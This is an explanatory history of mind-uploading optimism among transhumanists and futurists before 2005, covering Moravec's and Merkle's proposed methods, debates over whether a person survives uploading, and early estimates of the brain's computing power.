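# Uploading optimism among transhumanists and futurists before 2005

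## What uploading meant and who proposed it

Uploading means copying or moving a person's mind from the brain into a computer, which then runs that mind as software. The resulting mind is usually called an upload or an emulation. Nobody has uploaded a human being, but between about 1986 and 2004 a small group of roboticists, science-fiction writers, economists and futurists argued that it would become possible and would let people keep a place in a world of superhuman machines. Many called themselves transhumanists, meaning they wanted to use technology to go beyond the limits of the human body and mind.

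Their optimism about uploading could mean several things. A person may expect a technology to work without wanting it, or want it for himself without thinking that it makes the world safer. For these writers, the belief about safety is the hardest to establish. They may have thought that copied humans would be less dangerous than artificial intelligence (AI) built from scratch, or only that uploading was possible, attractive or bound to happen.

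### What counts as an upload

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, a transhumanist himself, described the procedure in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005). It begins with a detailed scan of one brain, perhaps by microscopic robots that take it apart or by microscopes that photograph thin slices of it. Both methods destroy the brain. The next step is to reconstruct the network of neurons from the scan and combine it with computational models of each type of neuron. A powerful computer then runs the whole structure. If this works, the original mind exists as software, with its memory and personality, and can live in a robot body or a virtual world. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, also described a gradual route, in which artificial parts replace the brain piece by piece.

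The most exact definition came slightly after the period, from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) in *Whole Brain Emulation*. They distinguished a simulation, which reproduces only a system's outward behaviour, from an emulation, which also reproduces its inner process. In their notation, a system in state x(t) receives an input I, changes by the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and produces the output O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, from the same starting state and inputs. It emulates the first only if it also changes by the rule f, apart from a relabelling of the states. A model of a brain probably cannot meet this standard strictly, because the brain is likely to be chaotic and small errors would grow. They therefore suggested requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already present in the brain.

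People who design an AI from scratch have to find some way to produce intelligence. On Sandberg and Bostrom's hypothesis, the makers of an upload need only a database of the brain's low-level details and the local rules by which its state changes from moment to moment. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it entirely possible to have all of this and still not see how the parts produce intelligence or consciousness. This affects how the dangers of the two compare, because an upload would have familiar human motives, but its makers might understand its workings no better than they understood the brain they copied.

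Intelligence amplification (IA) raises a person's abilities through computers, networks or neural links, without moving the mind out of the brain. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, treated it as a separate route to superhuman intelligence. His *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) listed four routes: computers that wake up, networks that wake up, interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Uploading is not among them. The line between IA and uploading can still blur, because a person who handed more and more of his thinking to outside software might eventually not need his brain. Sandberg and Bostrom considered this case and called it a transition to a posthuman state rather than brain emulation.

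Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed several ways of moving a mind. In the best known, a robot surgeon replaces the brain with software bit by bit. *Dualism Through Reductionism* (Moravec, 1986) also offers a method for people who dislike surgery, though it is harder to classify as uploading. You wear a small computer, perhaps as eyeglasses, through the prime of your life. It comes with a general model of human mentality and your genetic makeup, and it watches and listens until it can predict your every response and fool your friends on the telephone. When you die, it goes into a mechanical body and takes over your life.

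Moravec counted this as a transfer of the mind. By the definition above it is a simulation, because the computer learns what you do without copying how your brain does it. The record may also hold too little information to reconstruct a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that the brain has at least 10¹⁴ synaptic strengths, spread over a matrix of 10²² possible connections, and that a lifetime's record of experiences and actions contains less than 2 × 10¹⁴ bits. That is at most about two bits for each synapse's strength, with none left to specify which neurons the synapse connects. Brainwave readings would add to the record, but Moravec made those optional.

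### Downloading, transmigration and whole brain emulation

In 1986, Moravec described the procedure under the heading "Transmigration", an old word for the passage of a soul into a new body. Others called it "downloading". The Extropians, a transhumanist group centred in California, settled on "uploading" by analogy with computer networks, where files are uploaded to a larger machine and downloaded to a smaller one. The Extropy Institute's *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* called it unlikely that anyone would willingly move into hardware less capable than a brain. In a post to the group's mailing list, Anders Sandberg (1997), then a student in Sweden and later Bostrom's co-author, also used "upload" to mean the person who results from the procedure.

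Transhumanists tended to include the benefits of uploading in their definitions of it. More (2001), the philosopher who led the Extropians, defined it as the transfer of a personality to a synthetic device to make it easier to upgrade one's intelligence, modify oneself and keep a backup in case of accident. Bostrom (1998), drafting an answer to "What is uploading?" for a list of common questions, also mentioned backups and indefinite life, but warned that uploads could copy themselves very fast and so make resources scarce. He was sympathetic to uploading and did not compare this danger with those of AI.

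The term "whole brain emulation" appeared around 2000 and later became the usual technical term. Randal Koene, a computational neuroscientist, writes on his personal site, *hello, world!*, that he and a small group of other pioneers introduced it around then. Carboncopies' *Randal A. Koene* gives him sole credit, but he founded that organisation. Den Otter (2000) independently supports the date, having told the Extropians that March about a new website for the "Whole Brain Emulation research project". He liked the site for reasons of personal survival and recommended it as useful for the list's "current upload vs AI debate", so by then members were arguing over the two technologies as rivals.

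### Moore's law and the Singularity

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, noticed that the number of transistors on a chip was growing exponentially. Bostrom stated Moore's law as roughly a doubling of computing power every eighteen months to two years. At the slower rate, computing power grows about thirtyfold in ten years and a thousandfold in twenty, so it could seem that people only had to wait for a computer fast enough to run a brain.

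The Singularity is Vinge's name for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence takes over driving progress and older forecasts fail. The reasoning goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that its successors would leave human intelligence far behind. Some Extropians used the word in a milder sense, for the time when technological progress is fastest, before physical limits slow it.

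More's glossary dates Vinge's term to 1986. Vinge's own list, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, dates his first use of the idea in print to 1983, in the magazine *Omni*.

### The people and the places

Sandberg and Bostrom traced the idea of uploading to the scientist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined synthetic replacements for brain cells that would not break the continuity of consciousness. They also pointed to Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars* (1956), in which a central computer stores citizens' minds between lives. Philosophers had used similar cases as thought experiments, but Moravec wrote in his 1986 essay that he considered his proposals "real, highly desirable, possibilities for the foreseeable future".

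Harvard University Press published Moravec's book, *Mind Children*, in October 1988. It was the first popular account to describe an upload in technical terms. The children of the title, however, are robots descended from human culture, not copies of particular people, and Leithauser (1989), in *No Loyalty to DNA*, presented the book to readers of *The New Yorker* as the announcement of new forms of life. Moravec wrote about both robots and uploads, so a hopeful remark of his about robots is not evidence of what he thought about uploads. In 1989 Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist, wrote a technical report on how one might map a whole brain with electron microscopes. Sandberg and Bostrom regarded it as the first careful analysis of brain emulation.

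The Extropian movement began with a magazine. Max More, who had moved to California from Britain, and his friend T. O. Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* in late summer 1988. They meant the title as the opposite of entropy. *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel 2000), a critical portrait by an AI researcher who knew several members, gives the first issue's print run as 50 copies. An e-mail list followed in 1991, the Extropy Institute in 1992, a first conference in 1994 and a website in 1996. The website absorbed the printed magazine in 1997, when the magazine had several thousand subscribers. Most members were libertarians who wanted little or no government.

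*Extropy* also published much of the early argument about uploading. In the critical essay *Uploading*, Filiss cites David Ross on persons and programs (1992), Merkle on uploading consciousness (1993), Moravec's "Pigs in Cyberspace" (1993) and Robin Hanson's "If Uploads Come First" (1994). In that article Hanson, later a professor of economics, worked out how copyable workers would affect wages and population. Vinge had presented his essay on the Singularity in March 1993, at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored.

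The mailing list mattered at least as much as the magazine. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* provides a searchable archive of about 130,000 messages, written by some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. Hanson, Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young self-taught writer on AI, all posted there. Bostrom later admitted that the quality was uneven, but thought the best exchanges were well ahead of anything in print. In September 1998 Vinge joined a debate on the Singularity, and a selection of fifteen posts from it survives (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). That year Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to give the movement a more academic footing.

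"Dynamic optimism" was among the Extropians' official principles, and More's glossary included a mocking word, "disasterbation", for idle fantasies about catastrophe. As defined, the word applied only to people who ignored how likely a disaster was or how to prevent it, so it didn't cover serious work on risk. Still, a member who said little about the dangers of uploading may have been following the group's norms, so his silence is weak evidence that he had weighed those dangers and found them small.

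After 1998 the discussion reached a wider audience. The inventor Ray Kurzweil presented the idea of merging people with machines to a mass readership in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, replied in *Wired* in April 2000 with "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which questioned whether a person who had moved into a machine would still be human. Yudkowsky, who wanted to build an AI that could improve its own design, started the SL4 mailing list soon afterwards for people who already took the Singularity seriously. Bostrom's papers of 2002 to 2004 brought uploads into the academic study of existential risks.

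### Four claims about uploading

These writers made four different claims about uploading, often without separating them. The first is that uploading is possible, in that nothing in physics or the nature of the mind rules it out. The second is that it is inevitable, so someone will do it whether or not others approve. The third is that it is desirable, either for the person who uploads or for civilisation. The fourth is that it is safer than engineered AI, meaning that people are less likely to suffer a disaster if the first superhuman minds are uploads than if they are designed machines.

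None of the first three implies the fourth. Ruth, a hypothetical brain surgeon in 1999, has seen enough scans to believe that a computer could run a brain. She is sure that companies will pay for it as soon as they can copy a good engineer a thousand times. She would sign up herself, since she is sixty and doesn't want to die. But she fears an upload becoming the first superhuman mind, because it would keep its human ambition and resentment, and nobody would know which connections to change. She would rather see engineers begin with a machine whose goals they had written down and could check. Ruth is an uploading optimist by any ordinary standard, but she thinks an upload would be more dangerous than such a machine.

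Moravec's opening lines of 1986 show how easily the claims can be confused. He called mind transfer possible and highly desirable, and offered it as his answer to the "annoying certainty" that machines would overtake people in every area. He did not say there whether an upload would be more or less dangerous than a robot. Placing Moravec, or Vinge, Hanson, Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Bostrom after him, requires sorting each writer's statements by claim, and crediting him with the fourth only where he compares how dangerous the two kinds of mind are.

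## Moving a mind into a computer, and whether the person survives

Moravec's robot surgeon was both an engineering proposal and an argument that a person could survive uploading. The patient stays awake throughout the operation, so it is hard to identify a moment at which the patient dies. The main rival method, slicing up a dead person's brain and photographing the slices, relied far less on imaginary machinery but gave someone considering uploading less reason to think that they would be the one who woke up.

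### An operation on a waking patient

In Moravec's 1986 version, the surgeon replaces about 100 neurons at a time. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so at one second per group the operation would take about 27 years. In *Mind Children*, the surgeon treats whole layers of tissue instead. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from the book, tells the story from the patient's point of view.

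An anaesthetic numbs your skull but leaves your brain awake. The computer beside you is powerful enough to run a human mind but has no program in it yet. The robot surgeon opens your skull and lays a hand on the surface of your brain. Instruments in the hand map the chemistry of the first few millimetres in three dimensions and detect the pulses passing between neurons. The surgeon uses these measurements and a thorough knowledge of how human brains are built to write a program that models the top layer of tissue, then starts the program on a small part of the computer.

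The layer now exists both as tissue and as a program. The hand passes the signals that reach the tissue on to the program, so both work from the same inputs, and a screen highlights any difference between their outputs. The surgeon tunes the program until the match is nearly perfect. Then you test it yourself. While you hold down a button, electrodes in the hand override the tissue's signals and send the program's output to the rest of the brain. You should feel no difference when you press or release the button. Once you are satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent. The old tissue still reacts to its inputs, but its output has no effect, and the hand cuts the cells away and removes them by suction.

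The hand sinks a fraction of a millimetre and starts on the next layer, whose program exchanges signals with both the first program and the remaining brain. The surgeon repeats this until the skull is empty. When the surgeon lifts out its hand, your old body goes into spasms and dies. After a moment of quiet and dark, you open your eyes in a new body.

Strout (1994), in *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure*, called this a neat idea whose complications "boggle the mind". He had to add a step in which the surgeon's fingers, branching down to billions of tips, close off the blood vessels as they go. The button test is also incomplete, because it compares signals during a single session, when most of what a person knows is not in use. It might not detect that the program got a childhood memory wrong or would learn differently over the following year. For unused memories and later learning, the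 patient depends on the chemical map and the surgeon's understanding of it.

### Slicing a preserved brain

In *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures*, Merkle (1989) worked out what it would take to map every connection in one human brain, using equipment that existed or that ordinary progress would soon provide. He did not mention uploading. His reasons were curiosity, medicine and AI. He thought analysing natural brains might be quicker than rediscovering the principles of intelligence from scratch. The same map could therefore help engineers build an AI that was not a copy of any particular person.

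Merkle's plan begins by cutting the brain into about 70,000 sections, each one micron (a thousandth of a millimetre) thick and roughly 14 by 18 centimetres across. The largest sections of that thickness anyone had made were 12 by 16 millimetres. A large block of tissue can bend under the knife, and the usual remedy was to embed it in a harder material. If that proved inadequate, Merkle suggested building a cutting machine that works like a delicatessen meat slicer. The finest nerve fibres are a tenth of a micron wide, and Merkle wanted a resolution of a hundredth of a micron to trace their outlines. At that resolution the brain contains 1.3 × 10²¹ points. Because each section is a hundred points thick, electron microscopes have to view it from about 300 angles, and a computer then reconstructs its interior, much as a hospital scanner does with X-rays.

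Merkle calculated the number of microscopes from the number of electrons needed. Measuring a point to one part in 128 takes about 128², or 16,000, electrons, and the repeated viewing triples that. Scanning the whole brain in three years would therefore take a steady current of a tenth of an ampere. A microscope of the time could deliver at most about a ten-thousandth of an ampere, so Merkle needed 1,000 of them. At half a million dollars each, they would cost half of his billion-dollar budget.

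Computing was far more expensive. Merkle allowed 10,000 operations for each point, which would have cost $340 billion at 1989 prices. He assumed the cost would keep falling a hundredfold every decade, to $3.4 billion after ten years and $34 million after twenty. His total of less than a billion dollars "within one to two decades" therefore required waiting through much of the second decade. Nobody had mapped a whole human brain by 2009, when the twenty years ended.

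The idea of automating the work held up better. When Merkle wrote, the most dramatic success was a tiny worm's nervous system, 338 cells by his count, which people had traced by eye. In 2004 Denk and Horstmann published a method that repeatedly images the exposed face of a block of tissue and then shaves off a layer. According to *Electron Microscopy of Brain Tissue*, the layers are about 50 nanometres thick, a twentieth as thick as Merkle's sections.

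A map of the wiring also has to show what each connection does. Merkle was hopeful about this, because the two main types of synapse in the cerebral cortex look different under the microscope, and in every case studied one type excited the next cell and the other inhibited it. He expected chemical stains to supply much of the remaining information. Researchers at Janelia Farm, a campus of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, later could not tell which connections in the fly brain excited and which inhibited, because all receptors looked the same in their electron microscope pictures. They expected genetics to solve this soon, since flies are all alike in that respect. But they also thought that explaining learning and memory would require understanding the molecular machinery inside each synapse. This is a serious requirement for uploading, because a copy that could not learn would soon stop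 behaving like the original.

In *Extropy* in 1993, Merkle suggested waiting until a person had died before taking the brain apart for uploading. That avoids having to find volunteers for a fatal operation, but it leaves a gap, perhaps of decades, in which the person isn't conscious. Musick (1996) argued in a message to the Extropians' mailing list that such gaps make no difference. He wrote that anyone who believes in uploading already assumes that consciousness is a kind of program that transforms one very long number into another, and that it doesn't matter how long the computer waits between steps. The later essay *Killed by Bad Philosophy* also assumes that the self lies in a pattern, that of the neural circuitry. In its imagined future, our grandchildren ask why we let ourselves die when we could have preserved our brains for scanning.

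### The argument for survival

The argument that a person survives uploading is easiest to test as a list of steps. Moravec and his allies relied on every step, though Moravec did not present the argument this way.

1. A person is the pattern and process in the brain, and not the matter that carries it.
2. The body replaces its matter throughout life, and the person survives.
3. Replacing a small part of the brain with something that does the same work preserves the person.
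4. Therefore replacing the whole brain, one small part after another, preserves the person.

Premises 1 and 3 support the conclusion separately. If premise 1 is true, the speed of the transfer doesn't matter, and Merkle's slicing method works as well as Moravec's surgery. Someone who rejects premise 1 can still accept premise 3, but premise 3 gives them a reason to trust only the gradual method.

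Moravec called premise 1 "pattern identity" and contrasted it with "body identity", the view that a person lasts only as long as the body's material is continuous. To defend pattern identity, he typed the sentence "I am not jelly" and traced it from his brain through the keyboard into many printed books. He thought a person is like this message, which he claimed is still one message and lasts until the final copy is lost and nobody can remember it.

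John Filiss objected that Moravec had confused a thing with its representation. He argued that the thinking that led Moravec to write the sentence was real and unique, and that the printed words only stand for it. The objection works against Moravec's comparison with printed text, but less well against uploading, because an upload is supposed to keep thinking and a page is not. But Moravec himself went on to blur that difference. A programmer can often rewrite a program so that it reaches the same results by quite different steps, as the young Gauss did when he added the numbers from 1 to 100 in pairs. Moravec held that a person would survive such rewriting even if it skipped operations "that don't matter in the long run". He then supposed that a superintelligent reader could work out the future of a person described in a book, and that this person would feel as real as any other. It is then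 unclear what the pattern is, or what would damage it. Moravec admitted that he was not prepared to take the idea further.

Premise 2 comes from *Mind Children*, where Moravec observed that people eat and excrete, that new cells replace old ones, and that cells rebuild their own parts. Filiss thought this was Moravec's best argument. It shows that a person does not depend on keeping particular atoms, but hardly anyone believed otherwise. Chalmers called the view that survival requires exactly the same matter an extreme one, "perhaps held by no-one". Most neurons in the cortex last a lifetime, while the body replaces the molecules inside them with others of the same kind. A defender of body identity can accept all of this as the continuity he asks for. Filiss added that the pattern changes too. A man who loses a thousand neurons to drugs is still the same man, so if change of matter counts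 against body identity, change of pattern ought to count against Moravec's view.

That leaves premise 3 with most of the work to do.

### Whether a program can stand in for a neuron

Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that human understanding is more than computation. He relied on Gödel's theorem, which implies that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. A mathematician can see that the statement is true, so in Penrose's view he cannot merely be following those rules, and the brain must depend on some physical process that no program can reproduce. The usual reply is that the mathematician sees this only if he knows that the rules are consistent, and people have no infallible way of knowing that about their own reasoning. If Penrose is right anyway, Moravec's patient has some protection,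 because the program's behavior would sooner or later differ from the tissue's in a way that no tuning could correct.

The philosopher John Searle's objection concerns a loss that Moravec's button test would not detect. In a 1980 article, Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese perfectly by following a book of rules for matching symbols. The man understands none of his answers, and Searle thought the same would be true of a simulated brain. Even if the man opened and shut valves in water pipes laid out like a Chinese speaker's neurons, Searle argued, nobody there would understand Chinese. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he considered silicon chips that gradually take over a patient's brain. One possible result, he wrote, is that the patient goes blind but hears his own voice tell the doctors that he can see a red object.

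Chalmers replied to this kind of view, which he called the biological theory of consciousness, by asking what would happen to experience during a gradual transfer. If it vanished suddenly when a surgeon replaced one part of the brain, we could divide that part into ten smaller ones and repeat the question, until replacing a single neuron, or less, ended all experience. If it faded instead, a patient who experienced only black and white would still sincerely describe seeing colours. Chalmers found both results much harder to accept than the possibility that experience stays the same.

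This is an argument from plausibility, and Searle could accept the strange result. But his patient knows that he is blind and is horrified to hear himself say otherwise. The patient's remaining neurons get the same signals as before the operation, so it is hard to see what in his brain could be thinking the new thought. Searle's defenders often say that a simulated rainstorm is not wet. Chalmers agreed, but pointed out that a simulated computer is a computer. Some properties depend only on how a system's parts affect one another, and he argued that consciousness is one of them. He granted that nobody knows how silicon could be conscious, but said the same is true of neurons.

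Filiss doubted, on more practical grounds, that an upload of the brain alone would feel anything like a person's emotions, because emotion also involves breathing, heart rate, glands and muscles. A simulation could in principle include the rest of the body, but neither the surgeon's hand nor Merkle's microscopes record it. An upload without the body might differ from the original in the feelings that restrain or motivate people.

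David Ross described a finer-grained version of Moravec's operation in a 1992 *Extropy* article. Tiny machines enter the bloodstream and replace each neuron with an artificial one that interacts with neighbouring cells as the original did. Ross insisted that the patient stay conscious, because otherwise nobody considering the procedure could be sure of surviving it. Filiss answered that staying conscious proves nothing. The artificial neurons are designed to affect neighbouring cells just as the originals did, so a dying patient would feel the same as one who was being transferred successfully. The upload's own word is no better as evidence. In Merkle's 1993 article, a fictional scientist asks an upload whether it thinks it is not itself, and it replies, "Nope, I'm me." Filiss remarked that quite a simple program could avoid contradicting itself.

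To get from one replacement to all of them, Chalmers imagined a man called Dave, whose surgeons replace one per cent of his brain each month for 100 months. If Dave survives each month, he seems to survive them all. Arguments of this kind can go wrong, since taking one grain from a heap never seems to stop it being a heap, yet taking them all does. Dave might likewise survive less and less as the months pass. But Chalmers saw no particular reason to believe this of the operation and not of ordinary life, in which the brain's matter also changes over the years. He thought it very plausible that Dave survives. The argument doesn't prove this, but anyone who denies it must explain which month ended Dave's survival or why survival should come in degrees.

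### Two copies, and an original who is still there

Unlike the gradual method, a scan can leave two candidates for being Dave. Moravec considered this problem by imagining a machine that takes a traveller apart, sends a description of every atom and rebuilds the traveller at the other end. If two receivers pick up the signal, two travellers step out, and Moravec said that both are the original person.

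Moravec avoided the contradiction by adding that a person is a process as well as a pattern. The two travellers begin to have different experiences and eventually become different people. He held that if someone kills one of them at the instant of arrival, nobody has died, because the other can still do everything the first might have done, but that killing one after a year is murder. He compared deciding where to draw the line to deciding when a fetus becomes a person. By the same reasoning, a recent backup would be some comfort in an accident, since it would preserve most of the person.

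Moravec counts the loss from an outsider's point of view, by what disappears from the world. By that measure, one of two identical travellers is redundant. But the traveller with the gun to his head wants to know whether he will survive. Chalmers made the point by imagining a twin identical to him down to the molecule. He would survive if someone killed the twin, but the twin's survival would not stop him from dying if he were the one killed, though it might be some consolation. Moravec regarded this fear of death as an instinct left over from a time when each person had only one copy. That explains why we would have the fear whether or not it was justified, so it cannot show that the fear is a mistake.

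Kurzweil accepted much of the pattern view but had doubts about copying. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he told the story of Jack, who replaces failing parts of his nervous system with implants and eventually has his whole brain scanned and rebuilt. His friends have no reason at any stage to say that he is no longer Jack. But if the scan does no harm, the old Jack still exists afterwards and does not want to be discarded. Kurzweil later imagined being copied himself while he slept. He would not agree the next morning that his old body had become unnecessary, so he doubted that the copy would be him, however well it remembered his life. He had difficulty reconciling this doubt with the case of gradual replacement, which can end with exactly the same machine as a scan.

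Chalmers turned that difficulty into two arguments that both seem sound but reach opposite conclusions. In the first, a scan leaves Dave's body unharmed, so there is now a BioDave and a DigiDave. BioDave seems to be the one who owns Dave's house and is married to his wife. If DigiDave is not Dave in this case, it would be odd for him to become Dave just because the scanner destroys the body. The second argument starts with the hundred months of gradual replacement and shortens them to hours, then minutes, then seconds. If Dave survives the slow version, it would be odd for him to die because the surgeon worked faster.

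A believer in uploading can say that Dave splits, as he might if surgeons put the two halves of his brain into different bodies. He is not identical to either result, since they are not identical to each other, but each preserves what matters in survival. Chalmers took this idea from the philosopher Derek Parfit and thought it the believer's best reply. It does not settle whether BioDave or DigiDave owns the house. Chalmers thought the sceptic's best reply was that the intermediate stages of a gradual upload affect whether the person survives. If shipwrights replace a ship's planks over several years, it remains the same ship, whereas a duplicate is a new one. *Liberating Minds from Brains* also appeals to continuity, asking whether it is not obvious that "you" survive if consciousness is never interrupted.

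Chalmers leaned towards optimism, but said that he would hesitate before a destructive scan and would be happy to upload gradually. He cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, in which 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that a traveller survives a machine like Moravec's, and 31 per cent thought that the traveller dies. The survey did not cover uploading, which raises the further doubt about consciousness. On this evidence, the period's optimists had a respectable case for gradual replacement and a much weaker one for slicing, the only method whose cost anyone had worked out.

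### How the survivor behaves

If the optimists are right and the patient survives, he keeps any bad temper or grudge he had before the operation, but he can now think a thousand times faster and copy himself. The button test showed only that each layer of his brain sent the right signals during the operation, and the people who trusted him beforehand had never seen him with such powers.

Moravec also expected an uploaded person's new abilities to "dictate changes in your personality", many of which you would make deliberately by altering your own program. If you thought a thousand times faster, you would have time to research whether to catch a dropped cup, but you would be bored long before it landed, so you would turn down your boredom. Your thoughts would then grow so involved that you needed a larger short-term memory, and because a month would feel like a lifetime, you would enlarge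 your long-term memory too. Later you would exchange some of your skills for better ones from other people, until most of what you remembered had happened to somebody else. Moravec described all this with enthusiasm, but he did not ask which of these changes might make a person more dangerous, or who would check.

The argument that the patient would remain the same person does not show that his values would stay the same. Chalmers thought that a person could survive even the replacement of his whole mental architecture, provided that it happened gradually and each stage was psychologically continuous with the one before. On this view, a kind man could gradually become ruthless and still be the same person. Even if no upload edited himself, copying could change the values of the population. Hanson (1994) argued in *If Uploads Come First* that cheap, fast copying might again make evolution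 a powerful force on human values, since the uploads most willing to multiply would come to outnumber the others.

The brother would have just as much to fear if the sceptics were right and the patient died on the table, because the stranger who woke up in the new body would have the patient's memories and motives. In 1986 Moravec went further and denied any lasting difference between uploads and robots. He argued that competition would reshape whatever survived, so it makes "no ultimate difference" whether our machines carry on our heritage alone or together with copies of ourselves.

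## Estimates of the brain's computing power and the dates drawn from them

Moravec's operation starts with a computer beside the patient that can already run a human mind. To predict when such a computer would exist, he and other optimists estimated how many operations a second the brain performs. They then extrapolated the historical fall in the price of computing to find when a supercomputer, or a machine costing $1,000, would match the brain. Their estimates ranged from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, yet nearly all their dates for the hardware fell between 2004 and 2030. If computing power doubles every year, it grows ten-thousandfold in little more than 13 years, so even a large error in the estimate seemed to shift the date only a little.

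### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec came to the question by trying to make robots see. In the early 1970s, his laboratory's mainframe was far too slow for even simple stereo vision in real time, and he concluded that matching a whole nervous system was much further out of reach. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were fast enough and the field lacked only theory. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that his first estimate was about a trillion operations a second. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach this in ten years by connecting a million of Intel's new microprocessors, but nobody attempted it.

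For *Mind Children*, Moravec turned to the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its function is fairly well understood and is similar to what robot vision programs do. The calculation is easiest to follow in a later version, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998). The retina sends its output along about a million fibres, each carrying a report of edges or movement in one patch of the image about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to produce one such report. Matching the retina therefore takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so matching it takes 10¹⁴ instructions a second, or 100 million MIPS.

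In 1988 Moravec had used the same billion for the retina but multiplied it by only 10,000, which gave 10¹³. In *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991), he described this as the power of ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers. He later explained that he had first scaled up by the number of neurons, and had switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. This doesn't quite fit his numbers, because the 1998 paper gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000, which would have made the total only 10¹². The 1988 figure must have involved a different count or some further allowance. With the 1998 numbers, scaling by volume gives a result a hundred times larger than scaling by neuron count.

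In *Mind Children*, Moravec expected supercomputers costing $10 million to reach 10¹³ operations a second before 2010, and personal computers costing $1,000 to reach the same speed by 2030. Ten years later he estimated that matching the brain would take ten times as much computing power, but he hardly changed the date because computers had improved faster than he expected. He now thought their performance was doubling every 12 months, and expected $1,000 machines to match the brain in the 2020s. He chose that price because he thought nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to make "one ersatz-human" when millions of real ones were available. He expected intelligence to take longer, and predicted in *Rise of the Robots* that robots with this much computing power would start to rival human intelligence by 2050.

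Moravec supported his estimate by pointing to Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its specialized chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of only one in thirty, which would make the two players about equal. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. If the brain performed 10¹⁶ operations a second, an efficiency of about one in 3,000 would explain the match just as well.

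The retina method is also less suited to uploading than to robotics. Moravec's total allows each neuron 1,000 instructions a second, which he admitted was "probably not enough to simulate an actual neuron". He assumed very efficient programs that imitate what groups of a thousand neurons do together. Programmers can write such a program for the retina because people know what the retina does. To upload someone this way, engineers would have to know what each group of neurons does in that person's brain, including the groups that hold memories. Moravec's dates are therefore for a robot with human abilities, and a copy of a particular person might need far more computing power.

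### Counting connections and measuring energy

Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, counted the brain's parts instead. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations a second at each connection:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second.

He expected supercomputers to reach this figure by 2010. He gave two dates in the same essay for a $1,000 computer to do so, "around the year 2023" in a list and around 2020 in the text. He still gave 2020 in Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008).

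Counting connections requires no knowledge of what any part of the brain does, but it depends on averages that nobody knew well. Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, made a similar count and got 10¹⁶ operations per second, close to Kurzweil's figure. The agreement is partly luck, because Merkle assumed ten times as many connections as Kurzweil did, each working at a twentieth of the speed.

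Merkle, who also wrote the plan for slicing and photographing a brain, wanted a check that did not depend on such counts, so he used the brain's energy supply. The brain consumes about 25 watts, and he allowed 10 of them for computation. In an insulated nerve fibre, an impulse jumps between gaps in the insulation about a millimetre apart. Each jump discharges a stretch of membrane that acts like a capacitor, and recharging it takes about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. Ten watts can therefore power at most 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps a second.

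Merkle converted jumps into synapse operations by noting that people can recognise an image in about a tenth of a second. In that time a signal travels perhaps 100 millimetres and can cross at most 100 synapses, since each delays it by a millisecond, so one jump corresponds to roughly one synapse. He thought his result was an upper limit, because thicker fibres and uninsulated ones use more energy, and he doubted that it was wrong by more than a factor of ten. Kurzweil's figure is ten times higher, at the limit of that margin. After adding his own estimate based on the retina, Merkle settled on a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁶, but he gave no date for matching it.

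Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, took his lower figure, 10¹⁴ operations a second, from Moravec. For his upper figure, he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. He gave the product as 10¹⁷, though it is 2.5 × 10¹⁷. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. Assuming that computing power doubled every 12 to 18 months, he expected supercomputers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years longer for machines of that power. Bostrom also thought that Moore's law had little predictive value beyond about 2012, though his dates for the upper figure depended on it.

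He also noticed a difficulty with the lower figure. Unless engineers can write efficient substitutes for groups of neurons before they have built a whole brain, the savings will arrive only after somebody has built a human-level AI. On this argument, the first upload would need computing power closer to the upper figure. A postscript from 2005 raised the possible requirement further. Blue Brain, a project in Switzerland, planned to simulate 10,000 neurons in realistic detail on a computer performing 22.8 × 10¹² operations a second. Bostrom calculated that a whole brain at that level of detail would need about 2 × 10¹⁹. With the 100 billion neurons of his original estimate, the total would be ten times higher.

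| Author and year | Method | Operations a second | Date for matching the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
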